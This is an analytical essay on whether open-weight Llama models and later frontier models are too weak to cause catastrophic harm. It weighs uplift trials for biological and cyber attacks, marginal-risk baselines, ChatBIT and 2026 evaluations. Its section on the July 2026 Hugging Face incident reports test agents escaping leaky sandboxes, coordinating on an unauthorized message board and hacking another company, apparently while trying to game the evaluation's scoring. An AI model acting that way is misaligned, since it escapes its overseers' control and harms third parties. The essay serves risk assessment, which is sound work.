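The real chances are hard to measure. In the invented case, researchers would have to recruit 100,000 people working without the model to expect even one success, and no ethics board would allow the test anyway. Researchers instead measure some earlier stage and reason from there to the attack. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* attempts the second step. It starts from a hypothetical 10-percentage-point increase, due to AI, in the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza. The report then uses historical cases and expert judgment to estimate how much this would increase the risk of attack.

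Murray and colleagues ask experts how likely a criminal gang would be to build a given piece of malware if a certain coding task were the hardest thing its model could do. The experts give a best guess and a range, discuss their answers and then revise them. The results are still guesses, as Murray and colleagues more or less admit when they describe how little data exists on harm from AI. But they are estimates of the right quantity, the chance of harm given what a model can do.

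Marginal risk doesn't work well for assessing loss of control. Murray and colleagues compare an attacker who has AI with one who doesn't, but they note that loss of control has no baseline in the usual sense, because an AI system can't escape its operators in a world without AI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly recommends marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but not for new ones. So an argument that a release adds little to what people can already find on Google addresses only the fear of misuse.

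### Which world to compare with

The "chance without the model" depends on what else attackers have, which now includes other models. A developer can compare a new release with a world that has no modern AI or with one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and the choice can completely change the answer. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers are inconsistent about which comparison they use.

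Take the invented numbers again, and suppose that ten models are released in sequence, each raising an attacker's chance of success by a tenth over the one before. The chance rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 2.6 in 100,000. Each model adds no more than about 2,400 expected deaths compared with its predecessor, but together the ten add about 16,000 compared with the world before AI. A company that always uses the latest models as its baseline never has to account for that total increase.

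*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this way of approving releases a "slippery slope", above all for open weights.

Comparing a release with existing models, as Manning did with LLaMA and Falcon, works for a single decision but badly as a rule for everyone, because each company can then cite the others. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, point out that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety standards because a competitor had killed more passengers. They found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks refer to competitors' models in this way, directly or by implication.

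Meta is one of the six. Its February 2025 framework counts a model as "critical" only if the harmful scenario wouldn't happen without "this particular model". Read literally, that would let Meta publish a dangerous model if someone else had already published an equally dangerous one. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the rule.

OpenAI accepted part of this criticism when it released gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), its researchers judged that the release added little marginal risk, partly because similar open models already existed. They also wrote that developers should consider absolute risk, since a series of releases could push open models to a dangerous level "even without any clear step change improvements".

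### A claim about one day and a release for good

Meta's leaders were describing the models of the time, but released weights stay public as long as anyone keeps a copy, and what people can do with them changes.

People can remove the safeguards on open weights, train the model further, or connect it to search engines and other software. Tse and colleagues note that even when a developer keeps dangerous material out of the training text, a user can supply it later through a search tool, and the model can work with it. They conclude that a developer should judge open weights by the most a well-resourced person could get out of them, and set the danger threshold lower than for a closed model of the same ability.

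In the invented example, suppose the model is no better than a search engine on release day, so it adds no harm. Two years later, users have built better tools around it, and attackers who use it succeed 1.5 times in 100,000. The same weights now add 5,000 expected deaths, even though the release-day test was correct.

One good objection to this is that a model's size and design limit how far people can improve it. Zuckerberg told Patel that companies around the world had built new models on Llama 2's 70-billion-weight design, but that such improvements "can't go infinitely" and that each new generation is a big jump over what people can make from the old one. He offered no measurements, but it would be surprising if a 7-billion-weight model from 2023 could be trained to match today's best.

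The other objection is that by the time anyone has built those better tools, an attacker may have a better model to use with them. Llama 3.1 405B has dropped far down Epoch AI's ranking, and few people would choose it today for anything difficult. Defences may also improve. Tse and colleagues allow for this by including society's ability to withstand attacks in the threshold, so the same model can be acceptable in one year and not in another.

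These objections probably do hold for the early Llama releases, which are now old enough to be poor tools. They hold less well for a strong model, because an attacker will stay with an old model if it is good enough for the job, or if newer ones are closed and their developers watch for misuse. The second objection also brings back the baseline problem, because the old model stops mattering only once somebody has released a more capable one.

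### Judging each release afresh

The best reply on Meta's behalf is that it can decide separately for each model. Zuckerberg said on the Dwarkesh Podcast, "You want to look at it with each release." He added that he hadn't committed to publishing everything Meta made, and that Meta wouldn't release a model if there was a "qualitative change" in what it could do and releasing it seemed irresponsible. LeCun's remark that future systems are "a different story" is compatible with the same policy.

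Releasing the weights of a weak Llama 2 doesn't justify releasing those of a strong Llama 5. If Meta tests each model before deciding, the justification for a release comes from the test results. General claims about what language models can't do are at most a reason to expect those results to be reassuring.

A developer can decide afresh whether to release each new model, but cannot reverse the release of an earlier one. Tse and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests whenever something material changes, such as the tools a model can use. If a later test shows that a published model is dangerous, though, they can only suggest that others prepare for the consequences. The decision to release a model therefore has to account for the years in which people will use it, with some margin for improvements that nobody has thought of yet.

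The other gap is in the qualitative change Zuckerberg said he would look for, which is easy to notice if it comes all at once. No such sudden change occurs in the series of ten models, so a company that waits for one would publish all ten. When Patel asked for an example of a change that would make him hesitate, Zuckerberg said it was hard to answer in the abstract, and that what mattered was whether Meta could mitigate a harmful behaviour once a model showed it. His example was social media, where Meta sorts harmful content into 18 or 19 categories and has built AI systems to find it. Those systems work because the content passes through Meta's own network. When somebody runs a downloaded model on their own computer and asks it about a failed virus culture, the exchange does not pass through that network, so Meta has no way to intervene.

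## Were the Llama models too weak to be dangerous when they were released?

If Meta decides on each release separately, the case for releasing a model depends on its test results. The first LLaMA went through almost no relevant tests. The senators who complained about it in 2023 found little in its documentation beyond some measurements of bias. Anyone who says it was too weak to do serious harm has to infer that from tests of other models, most of which were later and stronger.

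### Llama 2: "marginal" and "mitigated"

Meta tested Llama 2 for dangerous abilities before releasing it in July 2023. *Llama 2* (2023), the research paper on the model, describes how employees, contractors and outside vendors tried to provoke harmful answers. Some of them checked whether the model could help someone make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Meta reported that the findings "were marginal and were mitigated", but gave no scores.

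"Marginal" describes what the model could do, while "mitigated" means that Meta then trained it to stop. Only the first matters much for an open-weight model, because a downloader can cheaply undo the training. The paper reports that, for the 7-billion-weight version, the number of prompts per tester per hour that got a harmful answer fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and retraining. That is a real improvement in the chat model's behavior, but it doesn't measure how much help the model gives once someone has removed the refusals.

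### RAND's exercise on biological attacks

The first outside evidence was alarming but weak. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a 2024 review, describes a 2023 exercise by Soice and colleagues in which three groups of three or four students with no scientific training used language models to plan a biological attack. The researchers concluded that such models would make agents capable of causing a pandemic "widely accessible". But they did not compare the students with people who had only a search engine, so the exercise does not show how much the models added.

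In October 2023 Gopal and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Llama 2 itself. They had hackathon participants use the 70-billion-weight model, including a version with its safeguards removed, to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The version without safeguards gave some participants nearly all the key information, but the researchers did not compare these participants with people using only a search engine either.

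RAND made that comparison in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). In the study, 45 researchers from RAND and Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, played attackers in teams of three. The main experiment had 12 teams and four scenarios, such as a doomsday cult seeking a global catastrophe. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a model the report calls LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan.

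Eight experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless) for biology and for operations, and RAND combined the two scores. Uplift meant a higher combined score than the internet-only teams. Those teams averaged 3.52, the teams with LLM A 3.64 and the teams with LLM B 2.96. Overall, the teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower, a difference that chance could easily explain. The experts rated none of the plans good enough to carry out.

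LeCun cited this study to TIME, but whether it included a Llama model is unknown. Mouton and colleagues say only that the models were available in summer 2023. They don't name them, so that readers won't draw conclusions about particular products. Llama 2 came out that July and the published chat excerpts date from August and September, so it could have been one of the models tested.

The study is also a poor test of open weights, because Mouton and colleagues did not examine fine-tuned models or models without safeguards. Teams using LLM A complained that it refused many questions, and one gave up and "defaulted to using Google instead". Teams using LLM B said it answered more readily, but that getting it to answer and checking the answers took time. A person who downloads a model can remove its refusals, which partly explain why these teams got so little help.

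Some of the study's findings support LeCun more directly. The worrying answers researchers found in the chat logs generally matched material already on the internet. The best plan came from an extra team skilled at getting around safeguards, but its members owed their success mainly to reading academic papers, not to the model. They also started late, and their plan skipped a final round of discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

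A model that adds no new knowledge can still provide uplift if the time it saves lets more people finish the job. One LLM A team said that the model "just saves time" and held nothing that was not in the literature. RAND also could not say much about beginners. Two extra teams with little knowledge of biology or of language models scored close to the bottom despite having a model, but RAND had no similar team without one to compare them with.

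### Why "no significant difference" is not "no difference"

None of the trials in this section showed a clear, statistically significant gain. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 per cent of the time. A trial with few participants can miss even a large effect.

Suppose a model doubles a beginner's chance of finishing a dangerous procedure from 10 to 20 per cent. Researchers give the model to 20 beginners and withhold it from another 20. On average, four people with the model would succeed and two without it. Chance often produces a gap that small, so the researchers would report no significant difference. If they repeated the trial a hundred times, they would find a significant gain only about seven times. To have a good chance of detecting the doubling, they would need around 200 people in each group.

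A small trial that finds no effect rules out only large ones. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that their trial could detect only changes of about one point or more on the nine-point scale, and that they would have needed ten times as many teams to confirm a change of 0.22. A rough calculation from their published figures gives a 95 per cent range for the models' true effect from about 1.2 points worse to about 0.8 points better. A gain of 0.8 would have raised the average internet-only plan's score by more than a fifth. Nobody knows how much that would change the chance of a successful attack, but it isn't obviously harmless.

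Mouton and colleagues write that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". LeCun's flat statement that the models did not help goes further than the study he cited.

### OpenAI's trial with GPT-4

*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, which OpenAI published on 31 January 2024, describes a larger trial of GPT-4 with 100 people. Half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet. Everyone answered questions on five stages of making a biological weapon, from choosing an agent to releasing it. Gryphon Scientific wrote the questions and graded the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model.

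Uplift again meant a better score than people got from the internet alone. With GPT-4, experts scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness, while students scored 0.25 and 0.41 points higher. On two of the five tasks, growing the agent and preparing it for use, students with GPT-4 reached the level of experts who had only the internet.

None of these gains was statistically significant by the standard OpenAI used. OpenAI had compared the groups on many measures, which made it more likely that at least one difference would look significant by luck, so it applied a stricter standard to each comparison. It noted in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed only that measure, because it would not have needed the stricter standard.

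That correction makes sense when researchers worry about reporting an effect that isn't there. In a safety test, missing a real effect is probably worse, as OpenAI pointed out. It described the result as "at most a mild uplift" and admitted that it didn't know how large an increase would be dangerous.

OpenAI's trial is relevant to Llama in one way that RAND's isn't, although it did not test Llama. Its experts used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing, which is close to what someone gets by downloading a model and removing its safeguards. The experts gained more than the students, who used the ordinary version and lost time trying to get around its refusals. The two groups also differed in training, so the trial can't show how much of the gap came from the refusals.

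GPT-4 was more capable than Llama 2, so if a GPT-4 without refusals gave experts only a mild advantage, Llama 2 probably gave them less. This is the best evidence that Llama 2 added little to the risk of a biological attack, although it came six months after Meta released the weights.

The trial could still have missed things. Participants had at most five hours, and the model had no tools such as a web browser. They only wrote answers, so the trial did not test whether a model helps with laboratory work. OpenAI was surprised by how easily people found step-by-step protocols online, and concluded that lack of laboratory access and practical skill was more likely to stop attackers than lack of information. If so, written tests focus on the part of the task where a model's help matters least.

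### Meta's tests of Llama 3

Meta tested Llama 3 much more thoroughly than its predecessors, and published results on the day it released the 405-billion-parameter model. The main research paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), covers weapons and hacking briefly. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes the hacking tests in more detail.

For the human trial, Meta recruited 62 of its own employees, half of them experts in attacking computer systems and half technical staff without that experience. Each had an hour to break into a practice system using only the internet, then an hour to attack a different system of similar difficulty using both the internet and Llama. Meta measured uplift by how many phases of the attack people completed and how fast.

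With Llama, the beginners completed 22 per cent more phases and took about nine minutes less over each, while the experts completed 6 per cent fewer phases. Neither change in phases completed was statistically significant, because people's results varied so much. No beginner completed a whole attack, with or without Llama. One participant wrote that the AI was as bad as they were at these challenges.

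A 22 per cent gain for beginners is what one would expect if Llama made hacking easier for the unskilled. It could also be noise or the result of practice, since everybody used Llama in the second hour, after an hour of attacking another system. Meta could have separated the model's effect from practice by giving half the volunteers Llama in the first hour. Two other problems may have reduced the measured gain. Some people had less time in the second hour because it overlapped with meetings, and some were reluctant to interrupt Llama's long answers because observers wanted complete output. Wan and colleagues acknowledge these problems and say that the trial could detect only large effects.

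Meta also had Llama models attack a Windows machine with known weaknesses, choosing and running commands without human help. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the 70-billion-weight model made 20 attempts and the 405-billion-weight model made 23. Both found the open entry points, but every attempt to exploit a weakness failed and neither model got in.

This supports the no-autonomy claim for Llama 3, at least for hacking. But Wan and colleagues used a fairly simple set-up, without advanced prompting, further training or software that helps a model plan and use tools. Anyone with the weights can try all of these methods, and the researchers wrote that a skilled or patient attacker who used such methods might do better.

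The phishing tests were less reassuring. Wan and colleagues had models write to simulated victims and try to persuade them to do things like open a malicious file. They used versions of Llama 3 without safety training, which was the right choice because people can alter the model. Human judges scored the 405-billion-weight Llama 2.62 out of 5 for persuasiveness, against 2.90 for GPT-4 Turbo, one of OpenAI's best models at the time. Wan and colleagues concluded that Llama 3 could help somebody run large-scale, moderately convincing phishing campaigns, but was unlikely to pose a greater risk than models already available.

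The victims in these tests were language models, so the results don't show how many people would have fallen for the letters. The automatic scores are also hard to interpret because Llama 3 70B both played the victim and judged the result. It rated 24 per cent of its own attempts successful, but only 14 per cent of those by the much larger 405-billion-weight model. Perhaps the smaller model was better at fraud, but its letters may only have been more persuasive to a copy of itself.

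### Meta's chemical and biological trial

Meta's trial on chemical and biological weapons was in some ways better suited to assessing open-weight models than the RAND or OpenAI trials. Teams of two spent six hours planning a fictional attack. Some teams had no formal scientific training, and others had some training and practical experience. The control teams used the internet, while the other teams also had Llama 3, connected to web search, software for running calculations, and a library of hundreds of relevant papers. Outside specialists scored each plan on criteria such as scientific accuracy and the chance of avoiding detection.

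Meta found "no significant uplift", whether it pooled the results or looked separately at each model and each type of weapon. It concluded that releasing Llama 3 had a low risk of increasing the danger of such attacks.

Giving the teams tools was a strength of Meta's trial, since people will connect a downloaded model to tools. But *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* does not report how many teams took part, what they scored or how large the difference was. It mentions a statistical analysis that ensured the sample was big enough, but does not give the size of effect the sample could detect. Its account of the trial also does not state whether Llama still had its safety training, which could have held the teams back as it did in RAND's study. RAND published enough figures for readers to work out what its trial might have missed, but Meta did not.

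### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 with a model card, a short description that accompanies the weights. In it, Meta wrote that it had run expert-designed evaluations of whether the models could help people plan chemical or biological attacks, and that the models posed no plausible risk of enabling a catastrophic cyberattack. Meta gave no scores for either risk, a step backwards from the detail Wan and colleagues had provided a year earlier.

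### Documented misuse

The clearest case of unwelcome use comes from China. In November 2024, Reuters reported on a paper from that June by six researchers at three institutions, two of which belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. According to The Japan Times (2024), the researchers adapted the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence and helping with operational decisions. They hoped to use it later for strategic planning, training and "command decision-making" (Daily Maverick, 2024).

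Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use of the company's models by the Chinese military was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". A Meta spokesperson added that a single "outdated" version of an American model was "irrelevant" when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI (Taipei Times, 2024).

Montgomery's reply was true but had little practical effect, since Meta could not take the model away. The spokesperson offered a better defense, that the marginal risk was small. China has its own AI developers, and a 13-billion-weight model from 2023 was not going to change the military balance. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta's open-source Llama model* mentions a claim that ChatBIT performs about 90 per cent as well as GPT-4, but this is hard to interpret without knowing which tasks it refers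 to.

ChatBIT shows that people whom Meta wanted to exclude could adapt its model to their own purposes. It doesn't show that they did any harm with it, and the reports describe a research project, not a weapon in use. The abuses in the senators' 2023 letter were real but minor.

The lack of worse cases is only mildly reassuring, because people found out about ChatBIT from a paper its makers published. Criminals rarely publish what they do, and Meta receives no record of how people use a downloaded model.

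### Verdicts by release

| Release | Biological and chemical weapons | Serious cyberattacks | Fraud and phishing | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, February 2023 | Probably too weak, judging by stronger models | Probably too weak, judging by Llama 3 | Capable: it wrote a scam letter for the senators | Almost certainly too weak, judging by Llama 3 |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | Probably too weak, judging by OpenAI's trial of GPT-4. Gopal and colleagues got dangerous information out of it, but had no comparison group | Probably too weak, judging by Meta's tests of Llama 3 | Capable | Almost certainly too weak, judging by Llama 3 |
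| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | No large uplift, but a smaller one is possible. Meta's evidence alone | No large uplift, but possibly some for beginners. Meta's evidence alone | Capable, at roughly the level of its rivals. Meta's evidence alone | Probably too weak, judging by its failed attacks. Meta's evidence alone |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | Not established. Meta's evidence alone, without scores | Not established. Meta's evidence alone, without scores | Almost certainly capable, judging by Llama 3 | Not established |

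The first two Llama releases were probably too weak to cause the large-scale harms that the claim was about. Later, better models gave people at most modest help in trials, so it would be surprising if the earlier ones had given more. Meta did not have most of this evidence when it published the weights. Its judgment about Llama 2 turned out to be right, and was based on tests whose results it summarized in a few words.

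Llama 3.1 is harder to judge because there was no stronger Llama model from which to infer an upper limit on its danger. Meta's trials make a large uplift unlikely, but they don't rule out a moderate one, particularly among beginners, who are the largest group of potential attackers. Meta could reduce that uncertainty for the weapons trial by publishing the number of teams and their average scores, neither of which would help anyone build a weapon.

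## Does the claim of limited ability hold for the models of 2025 and 2026?

LeCun says the claim still holds. He has left Meta and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a Paris company that builds "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world works and predict how their actions will affect it. According to Observer, AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. LeCun now has a financial interest in the claim that language models are limited, although he had been making it for years before the company existed.

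### LeCun's case in 2026

He gave his fullest statement in June, in a conversation with the journalist Steven Levy at VivaTech. Xataka, a Spanish technology site, quotes him as saying that AI is at least a way to spread knowledge, but for the moment not a way to generate it. He said it draws on stores of human knowledge and gives people easy access to them. He used the claim that AI does not yet generate knowledge, and a comparison to the printing press, to argue that blocking the technology as dangerous would be medieval. He conceded that language models are very good at mathematics and code, and French Tech Journal reports that he called them superhuman at translation and some coding.

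He also doubted that language models could act well on their own. He told Levy that nobody can build a reliable agent unless it can foresee the consequences of its actions, which he thinks requires a world model.

Yann LeCun has said all year that language models are a dead end. In a talk at Brown University (2026), he said the industry had invested hundreds of billions on the assumption that they would reach human-level intelligence, and called this "complete BS". In September he spoke at Sciences Po in Paris, just after Dario Amodei, who runs Claude's developer Anthropic, had called for a slower race to build the most powerful models. He answered that language models are very limited and are not a viable path to humanlike intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026).

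In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that incidents like this were "totally preventable" and came from poor oversight and design. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. They were supposed to be in sandboxes, or sealed-off computer environments, but "the sandboxes were leaky and horribly designed".

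LeCun spent much of the interview on other people's motives. He said that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement whose members worry a great deal about AI. He called Amodei "deluded" and said that Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, were frightening the public and hurting their own industry. These claims have no bearing on how a model scores in tests run by people outside the companies.

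### Hacking

The claim that language models have limited ability is weakest for hacking. In 2024, Llama 3 never broke into the computer that Meta had it attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has run much harder tests on later models.

AISI tests models on narrow tasks and cyber ranges. Narrow tasks check one skill at a time, such as finding a flaw in a program, at four levels from technical beginner to expert. Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

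In 2023 the best models managed narrow tasks at the apprentice level. In 2025 they began to complete tasks that usually require more than ten years of experience, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI also estimated that the length of the tasks models could finish unaided, measured by how long a human expert would take, was doubling roughly every eight months.

In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the simulated attacks from start to finish. Models from two competing companies improved at about the same time, so the jump is unlikely to be a quirk of one product.

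The ranges are easier than real targets in some ways. They have no staff trying to stop the intruder, they lack some of the defensive software a well-run company would have, and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. The intruder also starts with access to the network. A model that finishes a range could still fail against a bank or a power company.

But this is a long way from the models Clegg called "quite stupid". A criminal who can automate 20 hours of an expert's work can attack many more networks, including badly defended ones. At VivaTech, LeCun did not dispute the test results. He dismissed security fears by saying that email had brought spam and scams and that people had fixed those too. That argument is about how well society adapts, and someone could make it even about very capable models.

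### Biology

The evidence on biological weapons is conflicting. AISI reports that models first matched its experts on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology in 2024 and now score up to 60 per cent higher. They also do better than people with doctorates at writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment failed. In these tests, at least, models are now better than AISI's experts at giving roughly the kind of help that Patel described to Zuckerberg.

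Good advice may still not help a beginner much. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomized laboratory trial with 153 novices and models from mid-2025, and found no significant gain on their main measure. This is better evidence about uplift than AISI's scores, because the trial measured what people managed to do, while the scores measure how well a model answers. The result also fits OpenAI's suspicion, after its GPT-4 trial, that attackers lack practical skill more than information.

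The trial was still too small to settle the matter. If Hong and colleagues divided the novices evenly, each group had about 76 people, but a trial needs around 200 per group to have a good chance of detecting even a doubling from 10 to 20 per cent. The trial also can't show what a novice could do with a model from 2026.

LeCun's claim that models are too weak to be dangerous may still be right about beginners who want to make a pathogen, though nobody has shown that it is. His 2024 remark that "you can get it from Google" is a poor description of a model that diagnoses failed experiments better than people with doctorates.

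### New knowledge

Mathematics is a good test of whether models only return what is already public, because an unsolved problem has no answer to look up. Confirming that a problem is unsolved takes some care, though. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of the hundreds of open problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had instead found solutions in published papers, which is a good example of LeCun's point that models return what is already public.

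Epoch AI has since built a stricter test, described in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester who maintains the list of Erdős problems, picked 68 of the 652 that were still open for their interest and difficulty. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with 72 hours and a budget of $300. It has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

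*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports results for five AI systems. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, solved two of the 68 problems, a score of 3 per cent.

That is a modest score for a research mathematician's assistant, and a reason to doubt reports that AI has conquered mathematics. But two new proofs are enough to refute LeCun's claim to TIME that models cannot invent anything new. The models could not have memorized the proofs, because according to Epoch AI, the latest published training cutoff of any model it evaluated is June 2026, before any of these problems had a known solution. An old solution may still exist in an obscure paper that even Bloom has missed, though this is less likely for prominent problems than for minor ones. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, but Epoch AI counts solutions by anybody, including people who used no AI.

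On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a much bigger result, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on with Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain Lean and its library of established theorems, spent a day checking it. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the code proves the standard statement of the conjecture and that several independent checking programs accept it. They expressed "full confidence" in the proof.

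The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), a solver must publish the proof, wait at least two years and win general acceptance before the institute will consider paying. These prize rules aren't a reason to think the proof is wrong.

It is harder to establish how much of the proof came from Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he credits Claude with one specific step, choosing the length of a chain of calculations. His employer was about to sell shares to the public, so it had reason to welcome an account in which Claude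 did the hard part. But Alpöge admits that he has not mastered some of the mathematics in the proof, so he can hardly have supplied those parts himself.

LeCun could fall back on the weaker claim that models only recombine ideas people have already had. This claim has some support. Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, discusses a related result on the equations of fluid flow by the mathematicians Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster. Buckmaster gave considerable credit to the earlier ideas of two human researchers, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Guillen, also a mathematician, thinks his colleagues should receive such results with communal pride. But most human discoveries also build on earlier ideas. The weaker claim also should not reassure anyone worried about weapons, because a new method of attack is just as dangerous if its parts were already public.

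### Discoveries that are still in doubt

Several of the best-known claims of AI discovery have less behind them than the Riemann proof.

- **Yang–Mills.** On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics underlying physics, exists in the strict sense mathematicians require. It has not published the 1,147-page proof. A committee of five physicists is holding it until they are convinced it is correct, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).
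- **Kakeya and the Exponential Time Hypothesis.** OpenAI announced these two results on the same day, one about rotating a needle in as little space as possible and the other about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. It did release the model's output, and experts have begun to study it.
- **Navier–Stokes.** OpenAI published a solution to this famous problem about fluid flow on 8 September, with Lean code. A month later a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the code does not match the written proof. Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a valid solution. OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs.
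- **Astra's ten results.** OpenAI announced these on 1 August with Lean certificates, but none had gone through peer review at the time. SiliconANGLE points out that a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the problem people cared about.

Even if all of these failed, the claim that language models offer no new knowledge would still be false for mathematics. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems himself, told Quanta Magazine that AI models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done".

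The results' implications for other fields are less clear. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, discusses a large batch of OpenAI's results from early October in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (Marcus, 2026). He complains that OpenAI did not disclose its method or how often the model failed. He writes that the system might be a step towards general intelligence, or it might be a clever use of Lean in a field where a computer can check the answers, "with no generality whatsoever".

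Marcus's doubt is a good reason not to infer from a model's success in mathematics that it can invent a pathogen. A model working in the proof checker Lean learns within moments whether a step is valid and can try thousands of times, whereas a virus culture takes days, costs money and needs a person to do the lab work. Hacking is closer to mathematics, because a model can usually tell at once whether an attack on a program has worked. So if models become able to make discoveries outside mathematics, software security is one of the first fields in which to expect them.

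### The attack on Hugging Face

Clegg assured the public in 2023 that Llama 2 had no autonomy. The attack of July 2026 is the strongest evidence against a similar claim about current models.

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. An agent is a program that uses a model to choose and carry out a series of actions, looking at the result of each before choosing the next. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they found a way to communicate, got out, and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

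METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do unaided, then reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

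LeCun is surely right that the sandboxes leaked, and nobody seems to defend them. The US Treasury secretary also held OpenAI's management responsible. But a sandbox matters only if the model inside could do damage without it. If language models were unable to act on their own, the leaks would have harmed no one.

His other point, that the agents did exactly what OpenAI asked, is true only in a loose sense. OpenAI had asked them to do well in a hacking test, not to set up a message board, organise themselves by the hundred or attack another company. People supplied the goal, but the agents worked out the means themselves, against the wishes of the people responsible for them. That counts as loss of control, though not in its extreme form, since OpenAI contained the agents once it knew.

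The attack supports LeCun's long-held view that intelligent systems don't automatically want to dominate anyone. Nothing METR found suggests that these agents did, and they seem to have been trying to learn how to score well. His complaint that language models make unreliable agents also looks correct. But an unreliable agent that can break into a company is more worrying than a reliable one, and his prediction that such agents would work badly doesn't mean they would be harmless.

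"Totally preventable" also means something different for open weights, because the developer can't control whether someone who downloads the model uses a sandbox. A criminal won't use one, though a careful user will build a better one than OpenAI did. OpenAI owned the computers, wanted the agents confined and employed people to confine them, and it still took a week to discover that its agents were responsible.

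### The dead-end claim

Evidence from 2026 cannot show whether language models will ever reach human-level intelligence. After the Riemann proof, Elon Musk said that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that fully autonomous driving still did not exist, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive with 20 hours of practice, and that no robot came close to matching an untrained eight-year-old. He called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence" in a post reproduced in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026).

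Someone answered that the 17-year-old had also had 17 years of training. LeCun makes the same argument himself about the optic nerve. The objection shows that the 20-hour figure is misleading, but it supports his wider view that text alone leaves out most of what people know about the physical world.

On 29 October, LeCun and Randall Balestriero published a study in which they say a small model with well-chosen training data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, treats it as possible proof that size doesn't make a model good. If the result holds up, it is a reason to invest in companies like AMI Labs, but it doesn't reduce what the larger model can do for somebody who wants help with an attack.

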